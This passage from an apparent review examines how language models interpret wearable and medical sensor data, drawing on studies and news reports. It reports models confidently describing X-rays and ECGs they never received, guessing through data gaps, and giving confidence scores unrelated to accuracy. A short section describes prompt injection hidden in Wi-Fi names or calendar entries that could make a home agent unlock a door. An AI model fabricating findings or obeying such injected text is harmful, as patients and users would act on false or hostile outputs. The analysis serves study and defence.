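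Training a network specifically on one kind of signal doesn't guarantee that it will do well on that signal. In the emergency-visit study, PaPaGei was the only network trained specifically on pulse recordings, yet it came second to last on them. Larger versions of a network did not reliably beat smaller ones. Adding the conventional ECG measurements to a network's output consistently helped, which suggests that developers should often combine encoders with summaries.

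An encoder also ties a system more closely to particular equipment. The heart and pulse networks in that study were designed for signals with between 100 and 500 readings a second. A recording made at a different rate must be converted first, and a network trained on twelve-lead hospital ECGs may do worse with the single lead on a watch. A text summary such as "heart rate 72/min" has the same format whichever device produced it.

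The hardest errors to detect arise where the encoder connects to the language model. The combined system may produce a fluent and medically sensible report that is based more on typical reports than on the patient's signal. One test is to remove the signal and see whether the answers get worse. When Lee and colleagues withheld the wearable data from Claude Opus 4.6, which used no encoder, its score fell from 60.2% to 17.3%, so most of its correct answers depended on that data. A stricter test would give the model another patient's recording and check whether the report changed to match.

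More recent systems are designed to tie answers more closely to the sensor data. *LEAP-LLM* (2026) aims to preserve the arrangement of an ECG's leads and timing when a model answers a question about it. *TRACE-TS* (2026) aims to make statements about a person's activity traceable to the sensor data behind them. *MotionDecipher* (2026) uses language models to interpret movement signals from walking for clinical purposes.

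Comparisons between these designs need to give each model the form of input it was built for. *ECG-LLM* (2026) does this sensibly, comparing its own model, which takes the raw ECG, with ECG-Chat, which also takes the signal, and PULSE-7B, which received the same ECGs as images. All the models answered the same prompt, and another language model graded their reports against the same references. But as the developers acknowledge, ECG machines already print automatic measurements and diagnoses. Writing a standard report shows that the model has connected the signal to the right words, though it gives a hospital little new information.

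### Letting the model use code

The third remedy leaves the data in a file and lets the model run programs on it. The model receives a question and a description of the data, writes code or chooses a ready-made function, and explains the result in words. The program does any counting, and the developer doesn't have to guess every useful statistic in advance.

In the WearableQA test, running Python raised GPT-5.4's score by 20 points. Nearly all of the gain came from questions that combined two or more measurements, where its score rose from 45.7% to 76.5%. On questions about a single measurement, its score rose only from 59.1% to 63.8%.

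The amount of arithmetic explains much of this. To find which two measurements are most closely linked, Lee and colleagues' program computes a correlation for each pair, then repeats it with one measurement shifted by one, two and three days in either direction, for a total of seven correlations per pair. With ten pairs and four weeks of data, a model working without code would have to combine nearly 2,000 pairs of numbers, which a few lines of Python can do instantly.

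The test probably overstates somewhat how much writing code helps. Lee and colleagues used programs to produce the correct answers, so a model that can write a similar program has an advantage it would lack when a patient asks something vaguer, such as whether last week was a bad one.

Cui, Emami and colleagues (2026), in *If Only My CGM Could Speak*, tested such questions with a system for glucose data called CGM-Agent. The language model never receives the individual readings, which stay on the user's own device for privacy. A question passes through three stages:

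1. The model decides whether glucose data can answer the question and makes it precise. On Wednesday 10 January, "last weekend" becomes 6 and 7 January.
2. It chooses a function, such as one that calculates the share of readings between 70 and 180 mg/dL, and supplies the dates. Ordinary code on the device does the calculation.
3. It receives the result and writes a reply that states the period and the measure used.

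The researchers used glucose records from 19 people and two sets of questions. One set had 2,470 questions built from templates, which stated exactly what to calculate. Three of the six models got 94% of these values right to within 1%, and GPT-5.2 got 81%. Smaller, cheaper models did as well as the largest because choosing a function and filling in a date is not very demanding.

On questions based on what patients wanted to know, the best model, Gemini 3.0 Pro, got 88% right, and the weakest got 44%. When the researchers removed the first stage and passed the questions on unchanged, Gemini's accuracy fell to 82%. The questions came from interviews with only three people, who supplied 30. The researchers turned those into 1,710 by changing dates, periods and thresholds, so the test covers rather few distinct concerns.

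Most of the remaining errors came from interpreting the question, not from arithmetic. One person may count the afternoon as noon to five o'clock, while the model uses one to six. Cui and colleagues point out that both are reasonable, so their marking penalises the model for a defensible choice. That is fair, but the difference can still matter. If someone asks "was I low last night?" and the model checks six in the evening until midnight, the code may correctly find no low readings in that period but miss one at three in the morning. If the model states the period in its reply, a person who reads it carefully can notice the mismatch.

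Some questions cannot be answered from glucose data, such as whether splitting an insulin dose reduces the total. Cui and colleagues included 513 of these. Gemini 3.0 Pro recognised them best but still accepted roughly one in eight as answerable, judging by its reported precision. When a model accepts such a question, it can use a correct calculation to support a conclusion that the data cannot justify.

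The 94% score also depends on the functions being correct. Cui and colleagues used the same functions to produce the correct answers and to run the system, so a bug in one would make both wrong in the same way without changing the score. They also used Gemini 3.0 Pro to grade the results, including its own, though a manual check of 40 gradings agreed closely. They didn't compare the system with a model that received the glucose readings directly, so the study doesn't measure how much the functions improved accuracy.

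A developer can test a fixed function thoroughly, but it only handles questions that someone planned for. Freely written code can handle almost any question, but it may run without errors and still calculate the wrong thing. For medical use, fixed functions seem the better starting point. Cui and colleagues found that they could add functions for insulin and carbohydrate records without redesigning the system, and in a small trial with 132 questions the system got nearly every value right. They deliberately left out advice on insulin doses.

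Fast signals need another step, because no simple calculation on thousands of acceleration readings can answer a question about daily life. *SensorChat* (2025) works on several days of raw sensor signals, breaking the question into parts, querying the data for each, and assembling an answer. To answer "how long did I walk on Tuesday?", such a system needs an encoder or a conventional classifier to recognise walking in the signal before code can add up the minutes.

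### Is the problem the model or the input?

The simplest explanation of these results is that language models reason well enough but receive the numbers in a bad form. GPT-5.4's score on the same calculation questions rose from 45% to 73% with Python, which supports this explanation.

Gemini 3.1 Pro, however, scored 72.9% on the same test with the numbers as plain text and no code, slightly more than GPT-5.4 scored with Python. Feeding a model thousands of bare numbers therefore does not by itself prevent it from answering correctly. The weakness varies a lot between models, which suggests that better training can reduce it. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, so the scores from early 2026 may not be a permanent limit.

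Some errors persisted despite better access to the numbers. GPT-5.4 still got nearly a third of the health questions wrong when it could run code. Even the best model correctly answered only 40.5% of the questions that required predicting one measurement from another, which involve both the person's data and some physiology. In these cases, the model may be able to do every calculation it needs but still choose the wrong one or misinterpret the result.

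It is not yet clear whether models scored very low on CardioBench because they read ECG waveforms poorly or because the test used images. Images were also the worst format for GPT-5.4 in the WearableQA test, so the format may explain much of the result. But the models may instead be poor at reading ECG waveforms in any format. Daily averages contain none of the fine shapes that a cardiologist looks for, so a model could read them very well and still be useless for ECG waveforms.

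A direct experiment would test several current models on the same ECGs, presented as numbers, images, text summaries and encoder output. A further condition would let the models run code. The recordings would have to be unpublished, because models may have memorised public ones, and should come from several kinds of device. Cardiologists and the best conventional software would take the same test. Some questions should depend on the shape of a wave, because a text summary can too easily convey heart rate alone.

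The most informative condition would give the model every relevant measurement, stated correctly in words. If the model then matched the cardiologists but failed when given the numbers or the image, the problem would be extracting information from the signal, which encoders or code could fix. If it still gave wrong answers, the problem would be the model's reasoning or medical knowledge, and better input would not be enough.

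If a language model succeeded by using code, it would have shown some ability to analyse signals if it wrote its own program to find an abnormal wave, but not if it only called a hospital's existing ECG program and repeated the diagnosis. The patient might be equally well served either way. In the second case, a regulator would have to test the ECG program for its accuracy on signals, and the language model mainly for whether it chose the right program and reported the result faithfully.

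## What models do with missing, faulty or misleading data

Even a model that reads signals well will give wrong answers if the signal is wrong or never arrives. Someone who types a question to a chatbot knows what it received, but when a program writes the prompt from sensor data, the person usually sees only the answer. If the answer is "your glucose was steady overnight", they can't tell whether the model had all 96 readings from an eight-hour night or only six.

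When a model hallucinates a heart rate reading, the error is harder to catch than a made-up book title, which a reader can look up. Most people have no second record of their heart rate at three in the morning.

### How sensor data go wrong

Gaps in sensor data are common. *ActivityNarrated* (2026), a study of wearable movement sensors, lists hardware failure, battery limits and the wearer's own preferences among the causes. *Imputing Missing Data in Longitudinal Life-Logging Athlete Data* (2026) describes a public 31-day Fitbit dataset in which only 23 of the 33 users had sleep data and 19.54% of the data were missing.

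When readings are missing, the developer's code determines what the model receives. Suppose a CGM reads 112 mg/dL at 23:00, loses its connection, and reads 115 at 02:00. The code could leave out the 35 missing readings, repeat 112 until the connection returns, draw a straight line between the two values, or write "no data from 23:05 to 01:55". The second and third options make the person's glucose look steady, although it may have fallen to 55 and recovered. With the first, the model has to notice a jump in the time stamps, so only the last makes the gap explicit. A text summary can hide the gap completely, because software can compute an average from whatever readings are left.

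A sensor can also drift, meaning its readings slowly change even when the body doesn't. A glucose sensor that reads 2 mg/dL higher each day is 20 too high after ten days, though each day's data look normal. New hardware can shift the readings all at once. *Towards a General Intelligence and Interface for Wearable Health Data* (2026), which presents a model trained on Fitbit and Pixel Watch data, warns that consumer devices differ in hardware and signal processing, with little standardisation. The model's developers do not expect it to transfer to other makers' devices without further adaptation.

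*Missingness-Conditioned Spatio-Temporal Fusion for Human Activity Recognition from Low-Quality Wearable Sensor Data* (2026) tested networks that recognise activities from body-worn sensors. One standard network lost about two points out of 100 when scattered readings or short stretches were missing, but between 5.6 and 8.3 points when a whole group of signals failed together, such as every signal from one device. These were not language models, but for any kind of model, a brief gap leaves useful readings on either side, unlike a dead sensor.

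### Why a model guesses instead of declining

The ideal response to missing data is often "I don't know". Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that both main stages of training push models away from it. (They define a hallucination as a plausible falsehood, whether or not the prompt contained any data.)

In the first stage of training, a model learns to produce text that resembles its training text. Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so the model cannot work them out from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the theory predicts that the model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage, even if the training text contains no errors. A missing glucose reading is similar, since medical knowledge alone cannot determine what one person's glucose was at 03:00.

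In the second stage, developers refine the model and compare it with others on standard tests. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". Most give one point for a correct answer and nothing otherwise. Suppose a test question requires the range of a missing glucose reading, and the model has a 30% chance of guessing it correctly. Guessing earns 0.3 points on average and declining earns none, so a developer who wants a high score should prefer a model that always guesses.

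Kalai and colleagues propose stating a confidence target, t, in each question and deducting points for mistakes:

penalty for a wrong answer = t ÷ (1 − t)

With a target of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. (The paper's list of examples gives 2, which does not fit the formula.) The 30% guess now scores an average of 0.3 × 1 − 0.7 × 3, or −1.8 points, so declining is better. A model that is right 90% of the time should still answer, because it averages 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3, or 0.6 points.

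This explains what encourages models to guess, but not how often a particular model does. As Kalai and colleagues acknowledge, several training methods already reduce hallucination. A confidence target works only if the model's confidence is lower when it is more likely to be wrong.

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) identifies a second cause in models that accept images. Developers train these models on questions paired with the right image, so they never show the model what to output when the image is blank or belongs to another question. In one experiment, the researchers gave an open model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, further training on correct pairs only. The share of blank or wrong images that it treated as valid rose from 45% to 96%. A developer who trains a model only on clean sensor recordings could cause the same problem without noticing, because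 the model's scores on clean recordings might well improve.

### Answers about images that nobody sent

*Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often leading models describe an image they never received. The researchers wrote 200 questions in 20 categories, from chest X-rays to number plates, and sent them without images or any mention that the images were missing. A typical question was what type of fracture was visible in "this chest X-ray". They tested versions of GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and used GPT-5 to judge whether each answer acknowledged the missing image or expressed any doubt.

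When the image was missing, every model still gave a confident answer more than 60% of the time on average. The researchers call this a mirage and reserve "hallucination" for an invented detail about something the model did receive, though both are hallucinations in the usual sense. GPT-5 wrote a complete report on a chest X-ray that did not exist and found it normal. Gemini 3 Pro diagnosed a large stroke from a missing brain scan. When the researchers added an instruction to base all statements on the visual evidence, which a developer might use to make a model more careful, most models invented an image in 90% to 100% of cases.

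The second part of the study asked how well models score on standard image tests with the images removed. Four models kept an average of 70% to 80% of their normal accuracy across six tests. The researchers' counts for two of the models on three of the tests show the size of the effect:

| Test | GPT-5.1, with images | GPT-5.1, without | Gemini 3 Pro, with images | Gemini 3 Pro, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
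| MicroVQA (microscopy) | 61.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 32.1% |
| MedXpertQA-MM (medicine) | 65.5% | 43.9% | 77.8% | 37.9% |
| MMMU-Pro (academic subjects) | 76.0% | 47.9% | 81.0% | 44.6% |

Asadi and colleagues state that in every case the accuracy without images was greater than the amount the images added. By their own counts, this is false for Gemini 3 Pro on the first two tests. On MicroVQA, for example, it scored 32.1% without images and 36.7 points higher with them. Luck also accounts for part of the accuracy that models keep without images. The first two tests offer up to five options, so random guessing would score about 20%. A third medical test, VQA-RAD, has only yes-or-no questions, and a model that scores 75% on such a test with images would keep two-thirds of its accuracy by guessing at random.

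Luck does not explain everything. The researchers trained a small text-only model on 100,000 questions and answers about chest X-rays, without the images. On new questions from the same collection, it beat all the leading models and scored more than 10% above the average radiologist. It must have relied on patterns in the wording of the questions and answers.

They then told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three tests in the table. On MMMU-Pro, it did worse than before in 23 of 30 subjects, better in five and the same in two. Asadi and colleagues suspect that a model exploits more hidden patterns when it answers as if the image existed, and is more cautious when told to guess, but they did not examine the model's internal workings. Test designers commonly ask a model to guess without the image and discard the questions it gets right.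 The result undermines this check, because the check misses some questions that a model can answer without the image.

The researchers address this by discarding every question that any of the compared models answered correctly without the image. This removed about three-quarters of each test, and GPT-5.1's score on MicroVQA fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. That is below random guessing, which suggests that the remaining questions are mostly very hard. The cleaned tests are useful for comparing models, but they understate how well the models interpret images.

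### From a missing picture to a lost sensor

In one part of the *Mirage* study, researchers asked Gemini 3 Pro 200 times to describe and diagnose an ECG that they had not attached. They did the same for four other kinds of medical image. The model often answered "normal" or gave no diagnosis, but across all five kinds, it named diseases more often. The diagnoses it invented most often included a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment.

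The prompt in this part included a line falsely stating that it had one attachment. This imitates a realistic fault, in which an upload fails after the software has announced it. But the line makes models more likely to invent the missing content. Asadi and colleagues found that models noticed missing images more often in ordinary chat apps than through the developer interface, and that adding the line removed most of this advantage.

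OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a test in which the company removed the images from questions about charts. GPT-5.2 invented answers more often than its predecessors, partly because some prompts demanded a strict format, such as a single whole number, and the model followed the format instead of declining. The code that sends a dose to a pump also needs a number, so if the developer has provided no way to output "no reading", a model that follows its instructions has to produce a dose.

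A hospital could attach the wrong patient's ECG to a record. *ECG Mirage* (Liang, Zhu and Zhu, 2026) tested this case by giving four open models the written records of emergency patients and asking them to predict, among other things, who would need intensive care. Each model received the patient's own ECG image, the ECG of a patient with a different outcome, or no ECG. On the intensive care task, Qwen3.5-4B scored 52.3% with the right ECG, 52.5% with the wrong one and 53.4% with none, where guessing would score 50%. All four models did slightly worse on this task with the right ECG than with the wrong one. But on a second task, predicting whether a patient would deteriorate, both Qwen models did better with the right ECG.

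The results after further training are more informative, because a model that barely beats guessing can't get much worse. After a common method of further training, Qwen3.5-4B scored 74.7% on the intensive care task with the right ECG, 73.8% with the wrong one and 74.7% with none. It had learned to make useful predictions, but almost entirely from the written records. Liang and colleagues then trained it to favour the correct answer more strongly when it had the right ECG. That version scored 70.6% with the right ECG and 54.1% with the wrong one, so it depended on the ECG as intended but predicted less well than the first version. The written records may already contain most of what matters for this task. A doctor who sees an ECG attached to the prediction may wrongly assume that the model used it.

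These results apply most directly to systems that send a heart trace or glucose plot as an image. They are weaker evidence about readings sent as text, where a gap can be visible in the prompt. Claude Opus 4.6 answered some WearableQA questions without the sensor data, but those were multiple-choice, which encourages guessing. None of these studies measured how often a model invents readings when a live sensor drops out. Companies have replaced the leading models in the *Mirage* study with much stronger ones, so the rate for today's models could be quite different.

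### Ten years of Apple Watch data

In January 2026, Geoffrey Fowler, a technology columnist at The Washington Post, gave an early version of ChatGPT's health feature ten years of Apple Watch data, with 29 million steps and 6 million heartbeat measurements. Fowler's column, reprinted as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *I let ChatGPT analyze a decade of my Apple Watch data* (2026), reports that ChatGPT graded the writer's heart health F. After Fowler connected medical records as well, the grade rose to D. (It also changed when Fowler repeated the question.)

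ChatGPT relied heavily on VO2 max, the most oxygen a body can use during exercise. Measuring it properly requires a treadmill and a mask, and the watch only estimates it. Apple says it has validated its fitness measures, but independent researchers have found that the VO2 max estimates are an average of 13% too low. ChatGPT also emphasised heart-rate variability, the variation in time between beats, which the cardiologist Eric Topol considered too uncertain to be the main basis for a grade.

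Fowler then asked for a chart of resting heart rate over the decade and noticed large swings whenever a new watch arrived, which ChatGPT had treated as changes in health. Fowler could not prove that the watches caused the swings, but a jump that coincides with new hardware should make an analyst suspicious. Nobody had hidden this information from the model, and it should have connected the jumps with the dates of the new watches, or at least asked.

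Fowler's doctor rejected the F and said the risk of a heart attack was so low that insurance probably wouldn't pay for a further fitness test. Topol called the analysis "baseless". Anthropic's Claude gave the same data a C and, in Fowler's view, was also not critical enough of the VO2 max estimate. OpenAI replied that it could not reproduce the wide swings in the grade, that ChatGPT might weigh connected sources slightly differently in each conversation, and that the company was working to make answers more stable before a wider release.

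MedCity News' *WaPo Columnist and CMS Official Provide Dueling Narratives of ChatGPT Health* (2026) contrasts the column with the very different experience of Amy Gleason, an adviser at the US agency that runs Medicare, whose daughter also used the feature. One bad experience can prove that a fault exists, even if someone else has a good one, but neither shows how common the fault is. Fowler's request for a single letter grade was also hard to answer well, because it discouraged the model from qualifying its answer. The model's treatment of the new watches is more worrying, because anyone who upgrades a device could run into the same problem.

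OpenAI launched the feature widely in July with newer models. OpenAI says physicians tested it extensively with connected health data before release, but the launch announcement gives no results. OpenAI warns users that connected information may be incomplete or out of date, and advises them to check important details against the original source. There seems to be no independent test of the July version on real watch data. In WTOP News' *ChatGPT Health wants to help inform you about your health* (2026), Nick Tiller, a researcher at the Lundquist Institute in California, discusses a study, published in April, in which a third to a half of health chatbots' answers were problematic. He concedes that those models are outdated and says he has not yet seen anyone audit the current ones.

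### Text written by strangers

Some device data includes text that other people chose. The Penetrative AI experiments used the names of nearby Wi-Fi networks to work out where a phone was, and anyone can name a network. A café might call its network "City Hospital Guest" as a joke, or a traveller's phone might broadcast the name of a hotel in another country. The model would then reach the wrong conclusion even though the phone had reported the network names accurately.

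A stranger could also deliberately put an instruction in the name, an attack that security researchers call prompt injection. The same risk applies to calendar entries, food labels in photographs and any other text that a program copies into a prompt. A system that only keeps a diary would write a nonsensical entry, but one that unlocks a door when its owner gets home could let an intruder in.

OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 almost always resisted hostile instructions hidden in simulated emails and in the results of software tools. However, the test cases came from the same data the company used in training, so OpenAI does not claim that they measure resistance to new attacks. A developer can reduce the danger by marking such text as untrusted and never letting it trigger an action on its own. For example, a door should stay locked if Wi-Fi names suggest that the phone is at home but its satellite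 position does not.

### Checks before the model, and permission to decline

The simplest remedy is to filter out bad data before it reaches the model. Ordinary software can reject a reading that is too old, outside the possible range, unchanged for an hour, or changing faster than a body can change. It can also mark gaps in the data. But these checks miss errors that look normal, such as a glucose sensor that reads 20 too high, which is why the DiabAgent researchers included a biased sensor in their simulations.

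Marking missing data helps at least some conventional networks. In the activity-recognition study, two networks designed for incomplete data averaged 87.4 and 87.9 when readings or sensors were missing, compared with 80.7 for the standard network. A new design that also represents which signals belong to the same device reached 91.7. These networks learned to use the marks during training, whereas a language model given only the words "no data" in its prompt may or may not weight them correctly.

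A developer can also let the model decline to answer. Ahmed and colleagues compared several ways to do this with Qwen2.5-VL-7B, using three kinds of invalid image: blank images, images of the right kind but the wrong subject, and unrelated images. Another language model judged the answers. In each row, the first figure is the share of invalid images that the system treated as valid, and the second is the share of valid images for which it gave no answer.

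| Method | Accepted invalid images | Declined valid images |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 44.7% | 1.6% |
| Instruction to abstain when unsure | 7.0% | 38.0% |
| Model first decides whether the image supports the question | 0.8% | 71.4% |
| Separate program checks whether image and question match | 6.0% | 25.8% |
| Training with blank and wrong images | 6.0% | 29.2% |

Every remedy sharply reduced invented answers but also made the model refuse many valid images. Accuracy on valid images fell from 55.2% for the unmodified model to 45.4% with training and 38.4% with a separate checker. Training the model to decline unanswerable questions about valid images did not help, because it then accepted 77.3% of invalid images, far more than the unmodified model did. The training had to include blank and wrong images.

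The trained model's errors also depended strongly on the kind of fault. Averaged over four training runs, it accepted 0.4% of blank images, 3.5% of unrelated images, and 24.4% of images that were the right kind but not the correct image. If the same pattern holds for sensor data, a model could learn to recognise a dead sensor fairly easily and still accept yesterday's glucose trace or another patient's.

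The refusals could become a problem too, because the model also declined an average of 14.8% of valid images in the same four runs. If a monitoring system had that rate and 20 of every 1,000 inputs were faulty in the hard-to-detect way, it would refuse about 15 of the faulty inputs and 145 of the good ones, so roughly nine in ten refusals would be mistaken. Nurses who already ignore false alarms would soon ignore these too. Developers can adjust the balance after training, but reducing false refusals usually leads to more invented answers.

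A system in use can also repeat each question without the data and treat an unchanged answer as suspect. Asadi and colleagues report that, in a companion study, building such comparisons into a system of heart-imaging models cut its rate of invented findings to zero without reducing diagnostic accuracy. The check takes extra computing time and is less informative for healthy people, because a model might produce "your heart rhythm is normal" both from a normal ECG and from no ECG.

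A second sensor can give a model information that instructions can't. If a glucose sensor reads 60 and a finger-prick test reads 130, it's unclear which is right, but the software can hold back any automatic action and request another test. The second sensor should fail for different reasons from the first. Two glucose sensors on the same arm might both read falsely low while the wearer sleeps on that arm, and their agreement would make the false reading look more trustworthy.

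## Does the same input get the same answer twice?

Even when the sensor works and all the data arrive, a language model may give a different answer when it receives the same data again. When Geoffrey Fowler repeated the request for a heart-health grade, ChatGPT's answers ranged from F to B. Repeatability is how closely a system's answers agree when the input is the same. If repeatability is poor, a good test result is weak evidence about the answer a patient will get later.

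### Chance in the choice of tokens

Most of the variation is deliberate, because the software picks each token partly by chance. Developers control the amount of chance with a setting called temperature, which changes the tokens' probabilities like this before the software picks:

new probability ∝ (original probability)^(1 ÷ temperature)

Suppose a model is estimating the grams of carbohydrate in a sandwich, and the next token could be "28" (60%), "40" (30%) or "74" (10%). At a temperature of 1, these probabilities don't change. At 0.5, they become about 78%, 20% and 2%. At zero, the software always picks "28".

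Lowering the temperature never changes which token ranks first. If the sandwich really contains 40 grams, a lower temperature makes the right answer rarer.

Developers who use a model through its programming interface can often set the temperature, but people who paste their glucose records into a chat app generally can't.

### Other people's requests

At temperature zero, the same input should always produce the same output, but on commercial servers it often doesn't. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 article from the AI lab Thinking Machines, reported that the main cause was how busy the server was. Many engineers had blamed the chips, which do thousands of calculations at once and may finish them in an unpredictable order. But when the lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result was identical.

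The explanation starts with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a computer that keeps three significant digits might add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it works from left to right, it rounds 1,234 down to 1,230 after adding each 4, so the total is 1,230. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238, which it rounds to 1,240.

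A server processes requests from many users in batches. When the batch is large, the software can give each processor core a whole sum. When the batch is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software may split one long sum between several cores and combine the parts. This changes the order of the additions, which changes the rounding. An answer about one person's glucose can therefore depend slightly on how many other people are using the server at the time.

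The rounding differences are tiny and usually don't change the text. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran the same questions 50 times alongside varying numbers of other requests and recorded the probabilities of the leading tokens. About 90% of these probabilities varied by less than 0.01%, and roughly 1% varied by as much as 5%. The large changes occurred where two or more tokens had a real chance of being chosen. A rounding difference won't displace a token with a probability of 99.9%, but it can change which of two nearly tied tokens ranks first. The effect grew with the number of requests processed together and was about the same for small and large models.

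Once one token changes, the model continues from different text, so the rest of the answer can change too. Thinking Machines asked an open model from Alibaba 1,000 times, at temperature zero, to "Tell me about Richard Feynman". It got 80 different answers, all identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of the 1,000 responses gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". That difference is harmless because both are true, but the same kind of change could alter the first digit of a dose.

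Longer answers contain more near ties. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found the problem was worst in reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. A controller whose final output is only "0.4" may still have written several pages of working first.

The remedy is to make the software add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. With that change, all 1,000 of the lab's answers were identical, but the software ran more slowly. A standard set of 1,000 short requests to a smaller model took 26 seconds normally, 55 with the first version of the remedy and 42 after one improvement, still about 60% longer than normal. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a program for running language models, built on the lab's work.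 A device company that rents its model depends on the supplier to turn such a feature on, and a new chip or software version can still change the output.

A hospital that runs a small model on its own computer may not need the remedy. In *Same Patient, Different Order*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) sent a local server one request at a time at temperature zero, and in each of the twelve test conditions all 20 answers were identical. When they added other traffic, four of the twelve conditions produced more than one answer.

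### One photograph, 500 answers

In April 2026, Tim Street, who writes Diabettech, tested how much differing answers to the same input could matter to someone with diabetes. He used photographs of food, which stand in here for sensor input because, like glucose readings, they come from a device and can determine an insulin dose.

Street sent 13 meal photographs to four models, with a prompt adapted from iAPS, an open-source insulin delivery system. Each model received each photograph about 500 times, for a total of 26,904 queries. Every query used the lowest randomness setting available, which was a temperature of 0.01 according to a passage from Street's preprint that YeGoblynQueenne quoted in an online forum.

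The table shows variation as the standard deviation of a model's answers divided by their average, expressed as a percentage. It also converts the gap between the lowest and highest answers for a photograph into an insulin dose, at one unit for every 10 grams.

| Model | Median variation | Median gap, units of insulin | Largest gap, units of insulin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.4% | 0.9 | 13.6 |
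| GPT-5.4 | 8.4% | 2.3 | 16.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 2.9 | 16.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.0% | 4.7 | 42.9 |

The largest gap came from a photograph of paella. Gemini 2.5 Pro's estimates ran from 55 to 484 grams of carbohydrate, which would change the insulin dose by 42.9 units. Diabettech calls that a potential fatality, which is fair if someone injects the dose for the highest estimate.

So much variation is surprising at a temperature of 0.01. By the formula above, a token with a 51% chance would beat one with 49% about 55 times to one, and a 55% token would almost always beat a 45% one. Random sampling should therefore matter only when tokens are nearly tied. Rounding matters in the same cases, and the study cannot separate the two effects. Small differences probably grew because the prompt asked about each food separately. If a model's output first describes a dish as a larger portion,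 every later figure is based on that portion.

The gap between the highest and lowest answers also tends to widen the more often a researcher asks, and most users will never see the worst of 500 answers. The percentages better describe what a user will usually see. For a 60-gram meal and a variation of 11%, about two-thirds of the answers would fall within 7 grams of the average if they followed a bell curve. That is a difference of 0.7 units of insulin, which many people would accept. The rare answers far from the average are dangerous because the person gets only one number and can't tell whether it is typical.

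One reader commented that nobody should enter 480 grams into a pump if they have never eaten that much. Most people would question that figure, but they are much less likely to question 90 grams for a meal that contains 60.

### The same wrong answer every time

One of the 13 photographs showed a cheese sandwich made from two slices of bread, each with 20 grams of carbohydrate according to the packet. Cheese adds almost no carbohydrate, so the right answer was 40 grams. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and both Gemini models gave about 28. Claude's answers varied by only 0.3% over 510 queries, and every one was about 12 grams too low. Someone who relied on them would take 1.2 units less insulin than they needed each time they ate that sandwich. If one unit lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, it would end up about 60 mg/dL higher than intended.

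Repeatability and accuracy are separate parts of a model's error:

average squared error = (average answer − true value)² + variance of the answers

For Claude's estimates of the sandwich, the first term is 12², or 144, while the variance is less than 0.01. Making Claude perfectly repeatable would therefore hardly have improved them.

Asking several times and taking the median, or middle, answer reduces only the variance. Suppose 5% of a model's answers to a photograph are far too high. A single request then carries a 5% risk of a bad dose. The median of three answers is far too high only if at least two of them are, which happens about 0.7% of the time if the answers are independent. With five answers, it happens about 0.1% of the time. But the median doesn't correct an error that most of the answers share, so for Claude's 510 answers about the sandwich it is still 28.

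Street recommends asking three to five times and treating a wide spread as a warning. This would probably expose the paella problem, but it would do harm with the sandwich, because four matching wrong answers look like confirmation. Checking with a second model would have helped only if the user had picked GPT-5.4, which averaged 74 grams and was wrong in the other direction.

Models can also rank differently on repeatability than on accuracy. GPT-5.4's answers varied somewhat less than Gemini 3.1 Pro's. But on the five photographs with the best reference values, 37% of GPT-5.4's answers would have made the insulin dose wrong by more than two units, compared with 12% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's and none of Claude's. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the most dangerous errors, with 12% of its answers off by more than five units.

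Those five photographs are a small sample for judging accuracy. Street had packet labels for two of them and weighed or measured the portions for the other three. Four more had only estimated portions. The restaurant dishes, including the paella, had no reference value, so nobody knows whether 55 or 484 grams was closer to the truth.

### Stated confidence, and the missing comparison with people

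An app could deal with unreliable answers by hiding those the model marks as uncertain. Street's prompt therefore asked for a confidence score between 0 and 1 for each food, and the models always gave one. The scores averaged from 0.78 for GPT-5.4 to 0.91 for the two Gemini models, but they were almost unrelated to accuracy. The correlations ranged from −0.01 for Claude to −0.17 for GPT-5.4, where 0 means no relationship and 1 or −1 means a perfect one.

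Claude's estimates were off by an average of 17.3 grams when its confidence score was above 0.85 and by 9.1 grams when the score was lower. Only nine photographs had a reference value, however, so one badly judged dish could produce this pattern, even with each photograph repeated 500 times. The result is good evidence that these scores could not protect a user from bad estimates, but weak evidence that high confidence generally signals a worse estimate.

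The confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed would therefore not work with scores like these.

The most serious objection to the study came from a reader, who pointed out that Street had not shown the same photographs to people. If people with diabetes guess worse than the models, refusing the models' help makes them less safe. Street replied that although researchers have long known that people guess inaccurately, people's estimates generally vary less than the models', and that users trust a model's number without questioning it. Street gave no figures for either claim.

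Some evidence for the reader's view comes from Carbsnap, which sells a carbohydrate-counting app and so has an interest in the result. Its poster reports that nearly 40% of estimates by people who were not dietitians were wrong by more than 25 grams, and that the company's AI did about as well as dietitians. But differences between people who each guess once don't show how much one person's repeated guesses differ, which is the subject of Street's reply. A fair comparison would have people and models each estimate the same weighed meals several times. Street's follow-up, Diabettech's *Almost AGI?*, argues that newer models still haven't been shown to beat people at this.

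Other readers objected that the models got only a photograph. One said that adding brand names and other details gave estimates within a narrow range. Another always used the same plate, 19.8 cm across, to give the model a known size for judging portions. Both habits are sensible, and either might reduce the variation considerably, but Street set out to test what happens when someone only takes a picture.

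### Two pictures of one dinner

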